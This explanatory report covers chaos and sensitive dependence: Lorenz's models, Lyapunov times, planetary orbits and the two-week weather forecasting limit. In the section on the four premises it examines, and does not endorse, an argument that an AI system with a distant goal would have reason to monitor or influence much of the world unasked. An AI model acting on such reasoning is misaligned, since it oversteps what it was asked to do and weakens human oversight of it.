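# Sensitivity to initial conditions and how much of the present a distant outcome depends on

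## What sensitivity to initial conditions means, and the argument built on it

Sensitive dependence on initial conditions is a property of systems in which a tiny difference between two starting states grows into a large one later. This property, popularly called the butterfly effect, is the usual mark of mathematical chaos, which is behaviour that follows exact laws yet looks random. Most of the hard evidence for it comes from meteorology, where scientists have measured it best. People also apply the idea to economies, politics and history. There it suggests that for anyone pursuing a goal, whether a government, a company or an AI system, the further off the goal lies, the more of the present world it may depend on.

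### A rounding error in a model of the weather

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came upon the effect while testing a different claim. In the 1950s some statistical forecasters held that linear formulas could do as well as any other method. Such a formula might predict tomorrow's temperature in New York as a constant, plus another constant times today's temperature in Chicago, and so on. As Lorenz (1993) describes in *The Essence of Chaos*, he planned to generate artificial weather from nonlinear equations and see how well linear formulas could predict it. The artificial weather had to be irregular, because a linear formula can predict a repeating pattern perfectly by copying the last cycle. After many failed attempts, he found a model with twelve variables whose weather never repeated.

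Lorenz's computer took about a minute to simulate a day of weather and printed its results to three decimal places. To examine one stretch more closely, he typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted the machine. An hour later, it had simulated two months, and the new weather looked nothing like the old. He suspected a bad vacuum tube, but when he compared the two runs, he saw that they matched at first, then differed in the last decimal place, then in the one before it. The difference doubled about every four simulated days.

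The computer had been calculating with six decimals but printing three, according to *Edward Norton Lorenz*, Emanuel's (2011) memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences. *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon* (Campbell, 2025) gives one of the numbers, .506127, which Lorenz entered as .506. A gap of 0.000127 that doubles every four days takes about twelve doublings, or 48 days, to grow as large as the number itself. This is consistent with Lorenz's recollection that the resemblance vanished "somewhere in the second month".

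Emanuel and Campbell both give the usual date for the accident, 1961, which is almost certainly too late. Lewis and Lakshmivarahan (2024), in *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961*, date it to 1959. They cite the proceedings of a 1960 symposium in Tokyo, where Lorenz described the result in answer to an audience question.

The *state* of a system is everything about it at one moment that its later behaviour depends on. For a swinging pendulum, that means position and speed; for Lorenz's model, it meant twelve numbers, with all their digits. An *initial condition* is the state from which a forecast or simulation starts. It can come from any point in a system's history, and Lorenz restarted his simulation partway through an earlier run. A *deterministic* law allows only one future for each present state. The sequence of states that follows is a *trajectory*. Mathematicians picture it as a path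 through phase space, which has one dimension for each variable, so that a single point represents the whole state. If Lorenz had typed in all six decimals, the computer would have retraced the old trajectory exactly. The two trajectories diverged because he had started from a neighbouring point, not because of any randomness.

A system can amplify differences without being sensitively dependent. Suppose that a difference of one unit eventually grows to a hundred. In some systems, a difference of a hundredth of a unit would then grow only to one unit, so a forecaster who measures a hundred times more accurately will always have an error a hundred times smaller. In the systems that Lorenz counts as chaotic, the hundredth of a unit also grows to a hundred units, but takes longer. Better measurement therefore lets the forecaster predict accurately for longer, but not indefinitely. Lorenz's example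 is an old-fashioned pinball machine, in which each pin can multiply the angle between two balls' paths by ten. An observer who measures a ball's direction to a thousandth of a degree, instead of judging it by eye, can predict its path for two or three more pins.

Others had seen this much earlier. James Clerk Maxwell drew attention to unstable behaviour in 1873, as *Viscosity from Newton to Modern Non-equilibrium Statistical Mechanics* recounts. Henri Poincaré, who had met the problem in the motion of three bodies under gravity, wrote that a small error at the start can produce an enormous one at the end, and that "Prediction becomes impossible" (quoted in *Nonlinear Physics*). Few of their contemporaries took up the idea. According to Motter and Campbell (2013), in *Chaos at Fifty*, many dismissed the early findings as pathologies or artefacts of noise.

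Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, went beyond these remarks by connecting sensitivity to irregularity in a proof that makes few assumptions. The proof applies to systems with a finite number of variables, each of which stays within bounds. Such a system must eventually come back very close to an earlier state because there is only so much room, just as a golf green cannot hold an unlimited number of balls that all lie at least a foot apart. If small differences stayed small, the system would nearly repeat its past from then on. So if such a system never settles into repetition, small differences in it must grow.

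### Three meanings of "more of the present"

If small differences grow, a distant outcome seems to depend on more of the present than a near one does. "More" can mean at least three things, and the rest of the argument depends on which is true of a given system.

Predicting further ahead can require knowing the same quantities to more decimal places. To carry his simulated weather four days further at the same accuracy, Lorenz would have had to halve the error in his twelve starting numbers.

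It can also mean smaller features. A forecaster who starts from the positions of storms may need the individual clouds as well for a longer forecast, and then the eddies inside the clouds. The coarser description does not include these quantities, and extra digits on a storm's position do not supply them. A small feature is also not the same as a small error. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* points out that a flap of a butterfly's wings need not be a small disturbance at the scale of the butterfly. The paper traces this version of the butterfly effect to separate work that Lorenz published in 1969.

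Depending on more of the present can also mean depending on a wider area, and so on more variables. Physics in Action's *Why do weather forecasts go wrong?*, an explainer from Oxford, notes that even at the speed of sound a signal from Australia would need over half a day to reach Manchester. An Australian butterfly therefore cannot affect the clouds over Manchester an hour from now, however unstable the air is, but it could conceivably affect them a week from now. For a social outcome, the counterpart of a wider area would be more people, institutions and places.

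Lorenz himself kept these apart in the 1972 talk that made the butterfly famous. Its title asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas. The session's convenor supplied the butterfly; Lorenz had earlier used a sea gull. In the talk, which he reprints in his book, Lorenz said that errors in the coarse structure of the weather double in about three days, so halving them would by itself extend forecasts by three days. Errors in the fine structure, such as the positions of single clouds, double within hours and then cause errors in the coarse structure. The butterfly posed a further problem because its influence starts in a small volume of air and would have to spread. Lorenz thought that it might spread in turbulent air but not in calm air, and that it might never cross the equator. He left the title's question open, but added that a flap able to cause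 a tornado could equally well prevent one.

*Three Kinds of Butterfly Effects within Lorenz Models* (2022) later drew nearly the same distinctions. It separates sensitive dependence, the ability of a tiny disturbance to create an organised circulation far away, and the part that small-scale processes may play in limiting prediction. Much of the disagreement over the butterfly effect seems to be about which of these the phrase should name. Campbell quotes the atmospheric scientist Roger Pielke Sr., who answers the literal question about the tornado with "a categorical NO", and the mathematician Bo-Wen Shen, who calls the butterfly a metaphor. Tim Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, stresses the nesting of small eddies inside larger ones. Pielke may well be right about tornadoes, but Lorenz's two printouts would still have diverged.

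### A model with only three variables

In a separate episode in 1961, Lorenz, who wanted a simpler example than his twelve equations, visited Barry Saltzman, a meteorologist in Hartford, Connecticut. Saltzman was studying convection, the overturning of a fluid heated from below, and had seven equations with one solution that did not settle down. Lorenz noticed that four of the seven variables soon became very small in that solution, and the next morning he ran the equations for the other three alone. Those three variables behaved just as irregularly. When Lorenz telephoned with the news, Saltzman took it for "a quirk, nothing important", as Lorenz later told Lewis and Lakshmivarahan.

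The three equations give the rate at which each variable changes:

dX/dt = −σX + σY

dY/dt = −XZ + rX − Y

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X is the strength of the convection, Y the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and Z the departure of the vertical temperature profile from a straight line. The constant r measures how strongly the heating drives the fluid, σ is a property of the fluid, and b depends on the shape of the convection cells. Lorenz set σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28, a little above 24.74, where steady convection becomes unstable. The fluid then turns in one direction with growing oscillations until these become too strong and it reverses. Sooner or later it reverses again, and the number of oscillations between reversals follows no regular pattern. Lorenz was lucky that Saltzman had chosen a σ suited to water, because with a value suited to air the solutions would have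 been periodic.

Lorenz also found a way to follow the growth of differences by hand. Z rises to a peak on every circuit, and the height of one peak almost exactly fixes the height of the next. He idealised this relation as a rule for numbers between 0 and 1, which doubles a number below one half, and doubles a number above one half and subtracts the result from 2. Starting at 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and continues to alternate between 0.8 and 0.4. Starting at 0.301 gives 0.602, 0.796, 0.408, 0.816, 0.368, 0.736, 0.528. The initial gap of 0.001 doubles at each of these seven steps, after which the two sequences stand at 0.4 and 0.528. Two steps later they stand at 0.4 and 0.112. Forecasting each further step requires one more binary digit of the starting number, even though that number is the only quantity to measure.

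Motter and Campbell argue that the irregularity is not an artefact of the computer's rounding at every step. They rely on a property that mathematicians call shadowing. The computed trajectory departs from the exact one with the same starting point, but for a given stretch of time it stays close to the exact trajectory from another starting point nearby. Lorenz's rounded run was therefore as typical of the model as his original one.

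In this model, a forecast of twenty circuits needs the same three numbers as a forecast of two, but to more decimal places. X, Y and Z are the entire state, so there are no smaller eddies to discover and no neighbouring region from which an influence could arrive. With enough digits, a forecast could reach as far ahead as anyone liked, though Emanuel stresses that this may not hold for systems with many scales of motion. A distant outcome can also depend on a larger part of the present than a near one does without sensitivity to initial conditions. On a pond, the height of the water at a float ten seconds from now depends on a wider circle of the surface than its height one second from now, even if every ripple stays small.

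Lorenz was careful about applying his result to the real atmosphere, which scientists do not usually regard as either finite or deterministic. If precise "very-long-range" forecasting was impossible, he could not say whether the limit was a few days or a few centuries. At the Tokyo symposium, Jule Charney, a pioneer of computer forecasting, had already asked what would happen in such a system with many degrees of freedom, meaning many variables free to change independently. That is still the right question to ask before applying a result from three equations to a larger system.

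### The argument in four premises

The step from weather models to distant goals in human affairs takes four premises.

1. Small differences grow: two nearly identical states lead, in time, to very different ones.
2. Later outcomes therefore depend on ever more of the present state.
3. Economies and societies behave this way too.
4. An agent that wants to steer a distant outcome in an economy or a society therefore has reason to watch or influence more of the world than an agent with a nearer goal.

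Some people assert premise 3 outright. Richard Anthes, a former president of the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research, told Campbell that the butterfly effect applies to almost any complex system whose future state depends on its present one, including economics and political systems. Physics in Action ends with the question of why bread prices, crime rates and the spread of war might be even harder to predict than the weather.

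Premise 4 concerns an agent's *causal footprint*, the part of the world it has reason to monitor or influence in pursuing its goal. If the whole argument holds, a longer *horizon* (how far ahead the targeted outcome lies) is enough to enlarge the footprint, and an AI system with a goal set decades ahead would have a reason to monitor or influence much of the world even if nobody had asked it to. The argument depends heavily on what "more" means in premise 2. An agent that lived in Lorenz's three-variable world and cared about a later circuit would need more precise instruments, but its footprint would still be three numbers. Premise 4 holds only in a world where "more" means smaller features or a wider area.

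The next section uses the Lyapunov time (the time in which a small difference grows by a factor of about 2.7) to test premise 1. The report then uses weather forecasting to test premise 2. The two-week limit tests the part about smaller features, and the spread of influence across the globe tests the part about a wider area. The section on ensemble forecasts and averages examines what "depend" means in that premise, since changing a detail might change an outcome even where knowing the detail would not improve a forecast. The report tests premise 3 first on economies and then on social and political events. For premise 4, the questions are whether an agent can control a system that it cannot predict far ahead, and what a longer horizon requires of an AI system's goal.

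## Lyapunov times and the precision a longer forecast needs

The standard measure of how fast small differences grow is the Lyapunov exponent, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Suppose that two states lie a small distance δ apart. In a chaotic system, the distance between their trajectories after a time t is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ e^(λt)

where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. A system has as many exponents as variables, because a gap in one direction may widen while a gap in another closes. Almost any gap lies at least partly along the direction that widens fastest, and after a while that part outgrows the rest, so forecasters care mostly about the largest exponent. If it is positive, premise 1 holds for the system, at least while the differences are still small.

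The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long a small difference takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Doubling takes ln 2/λ, about 0.7 Lyapunov times, and tenfold growth takes about 2.3. Errors in Lorenz's twelve-variable weather model doubled every four days, so its Lyapunov time was just under six days.

A forecaster who can tolerate an error of Δ has a usable forecast until the initial error δ has grown to that size. Setting δ e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for the time T gives the horizon:

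T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, halving the initial error always adds one doubling time to the horizon, whether the forecast already reached two days ahead or two hundred. With a Lyapunov time of one day, a forecaster who wants another week must measure about 1,100 times more accurately, and the week after that requires a further factor of 1,100. A computer can easily carry the extra decimal places, about three for each week, but somebody also has to build an instrument that measures them.

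Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) stress in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* that the formula holds only if both δ and Δ are very small. For Lorenz's three-variable model, that means much smaller than the range over which the variables move. The condition is far stricter for a turbulent fluid.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, calculated how errors grow in an idealised pinball machine. A ball rolls without friction among three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, separated by gaps L of 5 centimetres. If the ball's path would miss the centre of a disk by a distance b, the ball meets the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and the bounce turns its path by 2θ.

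A second ball follows a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side. It meets the disk at an angle that differs from the first ball's by db/(R cos θ), so after the bounce the two paths differ in direction by twice that. When the balls reach the next disk, they are at least (2L/R) × db apart, which with these measurements is five times the original distance. This minimum is for a head-on hit, and glancing hits separate the balls faster.

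After N bounces the gap has grown by a factor of at least 5^N. An error the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, becomes 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could strike a disk in the middle while the other missed it. The horizon formula agrees, giving 11.9 bounces when λ is ln 5, or 1.6 per bounce, and Δ is 2 centimetres. If the ball could be placed only to a tenth of a millimetre, the horizon would be 3.3 bounces. Placing it a million times more accurately therefore adds fewer than nine bounces.

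AI Impacts concludes that nobody could predict more than twelve bounces even in principle, and treats this as a limit on what a superintelligent AI could do. The figure of twelve is approximate, because physics does not forbid locating the centre of a heavy steel ball more precisely than the width of an atom. But a further millionfold improvement in precision would again add fewer than nine bounces, so the exact limit on measurement hardly matters.

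### A hundred million years of planets

Newton suspected that the planets' pulls on one another might eventually disorder their orbits, and for three centuries mathematicians tried to show that they would not. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) recounts how computers settled the matter. Jacques Laskar, an astronomer at the Paris Observatory, used equations for the slow deformation of the planets' orbits rather than for their full motion. The equations had 153,824 terms, but a computer could solve them in steps of 500 years. In 1989 a simulation of 200 million years showed that the inner planets, from Mercury to Mars, move chaotically, with a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. Three years later Gerald Sussman and Jack Wisdom confirmed the figure by simulating the planets' full motion.

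According to Laskar, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to about 150 metres in 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in 100 million years. These figures round the growth rate to tenfold every 10 million years. With a Lyapunov time of exactly 5 million years, the error grows tenfold every 11.5 million years and reaches only 7 million kilometres after 100 million years. The rounding changes the final error twentyfold, but it moves the date at which the error reaches 150 million kilometres only from 100 to 115 million years, so the forecast horizon is much easier to estimate than the error. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015) puts the time for an error of one centimetre to grow to 150 million kilometres at 90 to 150 million years.

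Geologists date old sediments by matching them to cycles in the Earth's orbit, so a longer horizon is useful to them. Laskar, Fienga and colleagues (2011), in *La2010*, set out to extend the reliable period by 20 million years and estimated that this would require a hundredfold improvement in their model and its parameters, as the tenfold rule implies. Part of that improvement came from the Venus Express spacecraft, whose signals cut the uncertainty in the distance between the Earth and Venus from a few hundred metres to a few metres. The La2010 solution holds for about 50 million years. Zeebe and Hernandez (2025), in *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions*, still give 50 million years as the limit for calculations that use astronomy alone. With evidence from old rocks, their own reference solution extends to about 58 million years.

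Forecasting much further ahead is hopeless. By the estimate in *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (2008), a difference of about 10^-42 metres today, a billion billion billion times smaller than a proton, would shift the Earth's position by 150 metres in 500 million years. Computers round numbers far too coarsely to capture such a difference. According to Hippke's *Mean-element Parareal* (2026), two simulations that differ only in how they round the last digit lose all resemblance within about 100 million years. Hippke, who devised a faster way to simulate billions of years, therefore tested whether the method conserved energy, kept the slow rhythms of the orbits, and produced the same statistics for Mercury, not whether it reproduced the old trajectory.

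Mercury is the planet most at risk. Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the next 5 billion years, starting from positions that observations allow. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit stretched so far that it could hit Venus or the Sun. *Reduced solar quadrupole moment compensates for lack of asteroids* (2025) points out that a difference of a few centimetres in Mercury's starting position can separate a stable future from one in which the planet leaves the solar system.

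Later estimates have stayed close to that 1%. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) puts the probability at about 0.5% over 5 billion years, rising to 20% by 20 billion and 50% by 40 billion. *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss* (2026) gives roughly 1% for the Sun's remaining life. Kaib and Raymond made the largest revision in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future* (2025), where they added passing stars to several thousand simulations. The stars raised Mercury's odds of instability by 50 to 80% and gave the Earth a 0.2% chance of a collision or ejection.

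These percentages depend on the equations as well as the starting positions. When Laskar left out general relativity, which only slightly corrects Newton's law, the chance of a collision within 5 billion years rose from 1% to 60%. Measuring the planets more precisely would not have revealed that omission.

### Why a Lyapunov time is not a forecast limit

Lyapunov times range over many orders of magnitude. The table's figures for small bodies come from *Numerical analysis of Lyapunov Times for Trans-Neptunian Objects and Main-Belt Asteroids* (Wajer, Królikowska and Suchecki, 2026). The figure for air follows from a scaling rule that Valadão and colleagues use, in which the Lyapunov time of a turbulent fluid is about equal to the time its smallest eddies take to turn over.

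| System | Lyapunov time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulent air, with a wind of 10 metres per second over a kilometre | about 3 milliseconds | calculated from Valadão and colleagues |
| Lorenz's twelve-variable weather | about 6 simulated days | calculated from Lorenz's doubling time |
| The asteroid Helga | 6,900 years | Wajer and colleagues |
| Dziewanna, an icy body beyond Neptune | about 84,000 years | Wajer and colleagues |
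| The inner planets | about 5 million years | Laskar |
| Pluto | about 20 million years | Laskar |

A forecast can reach many Lyapunov times ahead if it starts accurately enough, so the middle column is not a list of forecast limits. The pinball's twelve bounces span 19 Lyapunov times, and the 50 million years of reliable orbits span ten.

The exponent is also an average, so the errors in a particular forecast may grow faster or slower. Formally, it is the growth rate of an infinitesimally small gap, averaged over infinite time. Researchers approximate it with two simulations that start a tiny distance apart. They let the second drift away for a while, record the factor by which the gap has grown, move it back to its original distance, and repeat. For some systems the infinite average does not exist, because a planet that eventually collides with another has no infinite future to average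 over. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar, 2023) therefore uses averages over finite periods, which depend on the starting state. In simulations of 5 billion years with almost identical starts, the Lyapunov time of the inner planets is most often around 4 million years. It rarely falls below 2 million, and it exceeds 10 million in about one simulation in a hundred.

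The Lyapunov times of small bodies can vary much more. Wajer and colleagues simulated 1,001 versions of each object, all compatible with the observations. For 2010 HE79, a body near Neptune, the results formed three clusters, so a single Lyapunov time would not describe it well. About 29% of the versions had a Lyapunov time near 4,000 years and 9% near 50,000. The other 62% clustered around 130,000 years, though their values had not settled by the end of the simulation. Versions in the 4,000-year cluster drift inward and encounter Neptune, while those in the 130,000-year cluster stay away from it.

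Some features of a system can be predictable long after its Lyapunov time. The asteroid Helga has a Lyapunov time of 6,900 years, but its orbit barely changes for a thousand times as long. Astronomers call this stable chaos. The inner planets behave similarly. Their Lyapunov time is about 5 million years, but their orbits remain intact after 5 billion years in about 99% of simulations. The usual explanation is that chaos quickly scrambles the directions in which orbits point but only slowly alters their shapes and tilts. Mogavero and colleagues consider this too general to account for the difference between these timescales. They computed all the Lyapunov exponents of a simplified inner solar system, not just the largest, and found that the smallest corresponds to about 500 million years. The small exponents belong to combinations of the orbits' properties that are almost conserved, and these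 seem to limit the chaos. Astronomers can therefore predict confidently whether the Earth will still have a similar orbit in a billion years, but not where on that orbit it will be.

The exponent can also make a forecast look better than it is, because errors also grow in ways unrelated to chaos. If a planet is slightly closer to the Sun than the forecaster believes, it moves slightly faster and gets further ahead of its predicted position with every orbit. By Hippke's figures, an error of one part in 100 million in the size of Mercury's orbit, about 600 metres, puts the planet more than 20,000 kilometres out of place within a thousand years. Exponential growth with a Lyapunov time of 5 million years would enlarge the initial error by only 0.02% in that time. The steady drift is larger at first, and exponential growth overtakes it only after millions of years.

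### Large errors grow at other rates

The 3-millisecond Lyapunov time in the table applies only to differences in wind of less than about 6 centimetres per second, the typical speed of the smallest eddies. Larger errors involve larger eddies, which turn over more slowly. Real weather forecasts work for days because they always start with these larger errors. If the horizon formula applied to them with the 3-millisecond figure, extending a forecast by one second would mean shrinking the initial error by a factor of about 10^137.

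Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues, in *Predictability in the large*, introduced a measure for errors of any size, the finite-size Lyapunov exponent. A researcher picks an error size δ and a modest growth factor r, such as 2, and records over many trials how long an error of that size takes to grow by that factor. The exponent is then

λ(δ) = ln r / (average time taken)

For very small errors, the finite-size Lyapunov exponent equals the ordinary one. In Lorenz's three-variable model it keeps that value until the error is nearly as large as the system's whole range, then drops to zero because the two trajectories can hardly get further apart. In turbulence it starts to fall at much smaller errors, in proportion to 1/δ², so doubling the error cuts the exponent to a quarter. With the wind in the table, an error of 1 metre per second grows by a factor of e in roughly one second, and an error of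 5 metres per second takes roughly 25 seconds.

The horizon is then the sum of the times that the error spends at each size on its way from δ to Δ:

T ≈ ∫ ds / (s λ(s)), from s = δ to s = Δ

Where λ(s) is constant, this reduces to the logarithmic formula. Where small errors grow much faster than large ones, almost all of the forecast time comes after the error is already large, so better measurement adds only a little time at the start. For a tolerable error of 10 metres per second, Valadão and colleagues' scaling gives a horizon of about 100 seconds in this example. Cutting the initial error from 1 metre per second to 0.1 adds about one second. Under the logarithmic formula, every tenfold improvement would add the same amount of time, however small the error already was. The next section covers whether weather forecasts have a limit that no precision can extend.

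### More digits for the same variables

Premise 1 is true of pinballs and planets if it refers to their exact positions. The horizon formula supports premise 2, that later outcomes depend on ever more of the present, in only one of its three senses, which is that a longer forecast needs more precision. The state in Hippke's simulations consists of 48 numbers, six for each of the eight planets. A forecast for 60 million years starts from the same 48 numbers as one for 10 million, with about five more decimal places in each. The formula doesn't add planets or enlarge the region of space that an astronomer has to observe, and a larger exponent would only increase the number of extra digits needed.

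Astronomers still add bodies to their models as they look further ahead. The 48 numbers are not quite the whole state of the solar system, and a longer forecast needs more precision, so it must include influences that a shorter one could ignore. The exponent does not capture this effect. Asteroids are minute beside the Sun, but Laskar and colleagues included five in most versions of their solution, and Zeebe and Hernandez use ten.

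Different influences matter over different timescales. Zeebe and Hernandez tested a suggestion that passing stars had altered the Earth's orbit enough to spoil reconstructions from before about 50 million years ago. In more than 400 simulations they found no effect over the past 56 million years, even though about 18 stars pass within about three light years of the Sun every million years. Over 5 billion years, a very close passage becomes likely enough to shift Kaib and Raymond's odds noticeably. The asteroids matter sooner, but a modeller may not have to track each one. *Reduced solar quadrupole moment compensates for lack of asteroids* reports that using a slightly smaller value for the Sun's flattening at the poles can compensate for leaving them out.

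## The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The atmosphere is a harder test of premise 2 than the planets, because it has features of every size, and the small ones change much faster than the large ones. Meteorologists have long held that this limits forecasts of day-to-day weather to about two weeks, however good the measurements become. If they are right, a longer forecast requires measuring smaller features as well as measuring more precisely, and beyond some point neither improvement helps.

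### How errors climb from eddies to storms

Six years after publishing the three-variable model, Lorenz proposed in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that some fluids follow deterministic laws yet look random to any observer. Two states of such a fluid that differ by a tiny error will, within a fixed time, become as different as two states picked at random. Shrinking the error does not lengthen that time, though it always does in the three-variable model.

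Suppose that a forecaster knows the air perfectly down to features one kilometre across and knows nothing about smaller ones. The half-kilometre eddies in the forecast are then guesses. Because these eddies push the one-kilometre eddies about, the forecast one-kilometre eddies soon resemble the real ones no better than random eddies would. This takes roughly as long as a one-kilometre eddy takes to turn over, and meteorologists then say that the error at that size has *saturated*. The error spreads to the two-kilometre eddies, to the four-kilometre ones, and eventually to storms 1,000 kilometres across. Each step takes longer than the one before, because larger eddies turn over more slowly. Meteorologists call this spread from small features to large ones *upscale error growth*.

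Instruments that also captured the half-kilometre eddies would make the climb start one step lower, so the forecast would gain the time of one extra step. In the kind of turbulence that Lorenz assumed, an eddy's speed is proportional to the cube root of its size. Its turnover time, which is size divided by speed, is therefore proportional to size to the power 2/3. Halving the size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the largest features turn over in a time τ, the forecast can reach no further than about

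T ≈ τ (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = τ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 τ

The terms shrink so quickly that six halvings, from 1,000 kilometres down to about 16, give 96% of the total. If the latest halving gained a forecaster one day, all further halvings together would gain only 1.7 days. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, uses a rounder factor of one half and starts from a model that forecasts accurately for seven days. Successive halvings then add 3.5 days, 1.75 days and so on, and the total never exceeds 14 days. With a factor of 0.63 the same sum comes to 19 days, so the argument implies a finite limit but gives only a rough value for it.

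The sum is finite only if the small eddies have enough energy. The *energy spectrum* gives the kinetic energy at each wavenumber k, the number of waves that fit into a given distance. If the energy is proportional to k^(−p), the turnover time is proportional to size to the power (3 − p)/2. Lorenz's assumption corresponds to p = 5/3. When p is 3, eddies of all sizes take equally long to turn over, so each halving of eddy size adds the same amount of time and the sum has no limit. Better measurement then always extends the forecast, as in the horizon formula for planets and pinballs.

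In *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, Rotunno and Snyder (2008) confirmed both cases after correcting an inconsistency in Lorenz's model. Lorenz had used equations for two-dimensional flow, which produce a −3 spectrum, but had assumed a −5/3 spectrum. The correction changed the results little, because predictability depends far more on the spectrum than on the choice of equations.

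The real atmosphere has both spectra. Aircraft data used in Durran and Gingrich's model (*Atmospheric Predictability*, 2014) show a slope of about −5/3 for features smaller than roughly 400 kilometres and closer to −3 for larger ones. Errors should therefore spread quickly through the scales of clouds and small storms and more slowly through larger scales. In a thesis on error growth, Leung found that the −3 range slows error growth even at the larger scales of the −5/3 range, so the fast growth may appear only in global models that resolve features of a few kilometres. In the two-dimensional equations studied in *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001), interactions among many eddies can make the large-scale motion more predictable, the opposite of what Lorenz described.

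The limit is also not quite absolute. Viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, so the halving stops there. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, therefore claim a limit only for disturbances much smaller than weather systems but still much larger than the smallest eddies. Below that size, errors grow exponentially and better measurement again lengthens the forecast, but only barely, because the Lyapunov time of turbulent air is only a few milliseconds.

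Palmer connects the strict mathematical question to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem was whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. Palmer called it unsolved in 2024, but an AI system has since solved it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, with a version for the proof checker Lean, that a flow can develop a singularity, a point where it stops being smooth, in finite time. The fluid in the proof starts at rest and a smooth force drives it, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). This answers the prize question but does not settle whether ordinary weather, without that particular force, has a finite horizon.

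### Where the figure of two weeks came from

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper, which meteorologists often credit for it. In the early 1960s the planners of the Global Atmospheric Research Program, an international project to observe the whole atmosphere, needed selling points to raise a great deal of money. Jule Charney, who had questioned Lorenz in Tokyo, chaired the committee and persuaded its members to find out first whether long forecasts were feasible. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (2023) reconstructs what happened next from Lorenz's later writings.

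The few global models of the atmosphere that existed disagreed about how fast small errors grow. Errors did not grow in Cecil Leith's model, doubled in ten days in Joseph Smagorinsky's, and doubled in five days in Yale Mintz's. The committee settled on a doubling time of five days, and its 1966 report put the limit on forecasts at about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer. At that rate, a temperature error of 1°C would grow to 7°C in two weeks and 64°C in a month. Lorenz recalled that the estimate made one-week forecasts look promising and one-month forecasts nearly hopeless, which left two weeks as borderline.

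This reasoning assumed a constant doubling time and did not consider small eddies. On that assumption, a tenfold cut in the initial error would have added more than 16 days to the forecast, so the committee's two-week figure was an estimate of what instruments of that period might achieve. The idea that no instrument could do better came from the 1969 paper. In its model, with the values Lorenz chose, individual clouds were predictable for about an hour, storm systems for a few days and the largest features for a few weeks. The two estimates rest on different arguments, but their rough agreement probably helped keep the two-week figure in use.

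By the time of Lorenz (1975), estimates of the doubling time had fallen from five days to between two and four, and the model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ran in the early 1980s had a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 days. The two-week limit stayed the same. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (2024) proposes calling it the "Predictability Limit Hypothesis" and compares its standing to that of Moore's law, the rule of thumb about progress in computer chips.

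Lorenz's 1969 model also gives unreliable numbers. It leaves out friction and the temperature contrasts between warm and cold air that give large storms their energy. Lorenz returned to it in 1984 because real forecasts had shown the weather to be more predictable than the model implied. In the original model, features between 625 and 1,250 kilometres across lost all predictability within a day and a half. When Lorenz put a gap in the spectrum, the same features remained slightly predictable on the fifth day. The mechanism may well be right, but a modest change in one assumption made predictability last about four times as long.

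Researchers now estimate the limit with full simulations of the atmosphere, usually in a *perfect-twin* experiment. They run one model twice from almost identical states, treat one run as the real weather and the other as the forecast, and record how long the two stay more alike than two randomly chosen days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) summarises the results. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2019 that starting errors ten times smaller than today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Falko Judt and Tobias Selz used models fine enough to simulate storm clouds directly, and found that errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

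Like Lorenz's sum, these figures estimate the *intrinsic limit*, which is how far ahead forecasts could be useful with nearly perfect data and models. A twin experiment assumes a perfect model because the same program produces both the weather and the forecast. If the program exaggerates or understates how strongly clouds affect storms, the estimated limit will be wrong, and comparing the twins can't reveal the error.

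### Nine or ten days in practice

The *practical limit* is how far ahead forecasts are useful with present data and models. Lorenz (1982) described the two limits as bracketing predictability, with the atmosphere's instability setting an upper bound and the skill of actual forecasts setting a lower one.

Forecasters usually measure that skill with the anomaly correlation. They subtract *climatology*, the long-run average for the place and season, from both the forecast and the real weather, and correlate what remains. A forecast that only repeats climatology therefore gets no credit. By convention, forecasts count as useful while the correlation is above 0.6.

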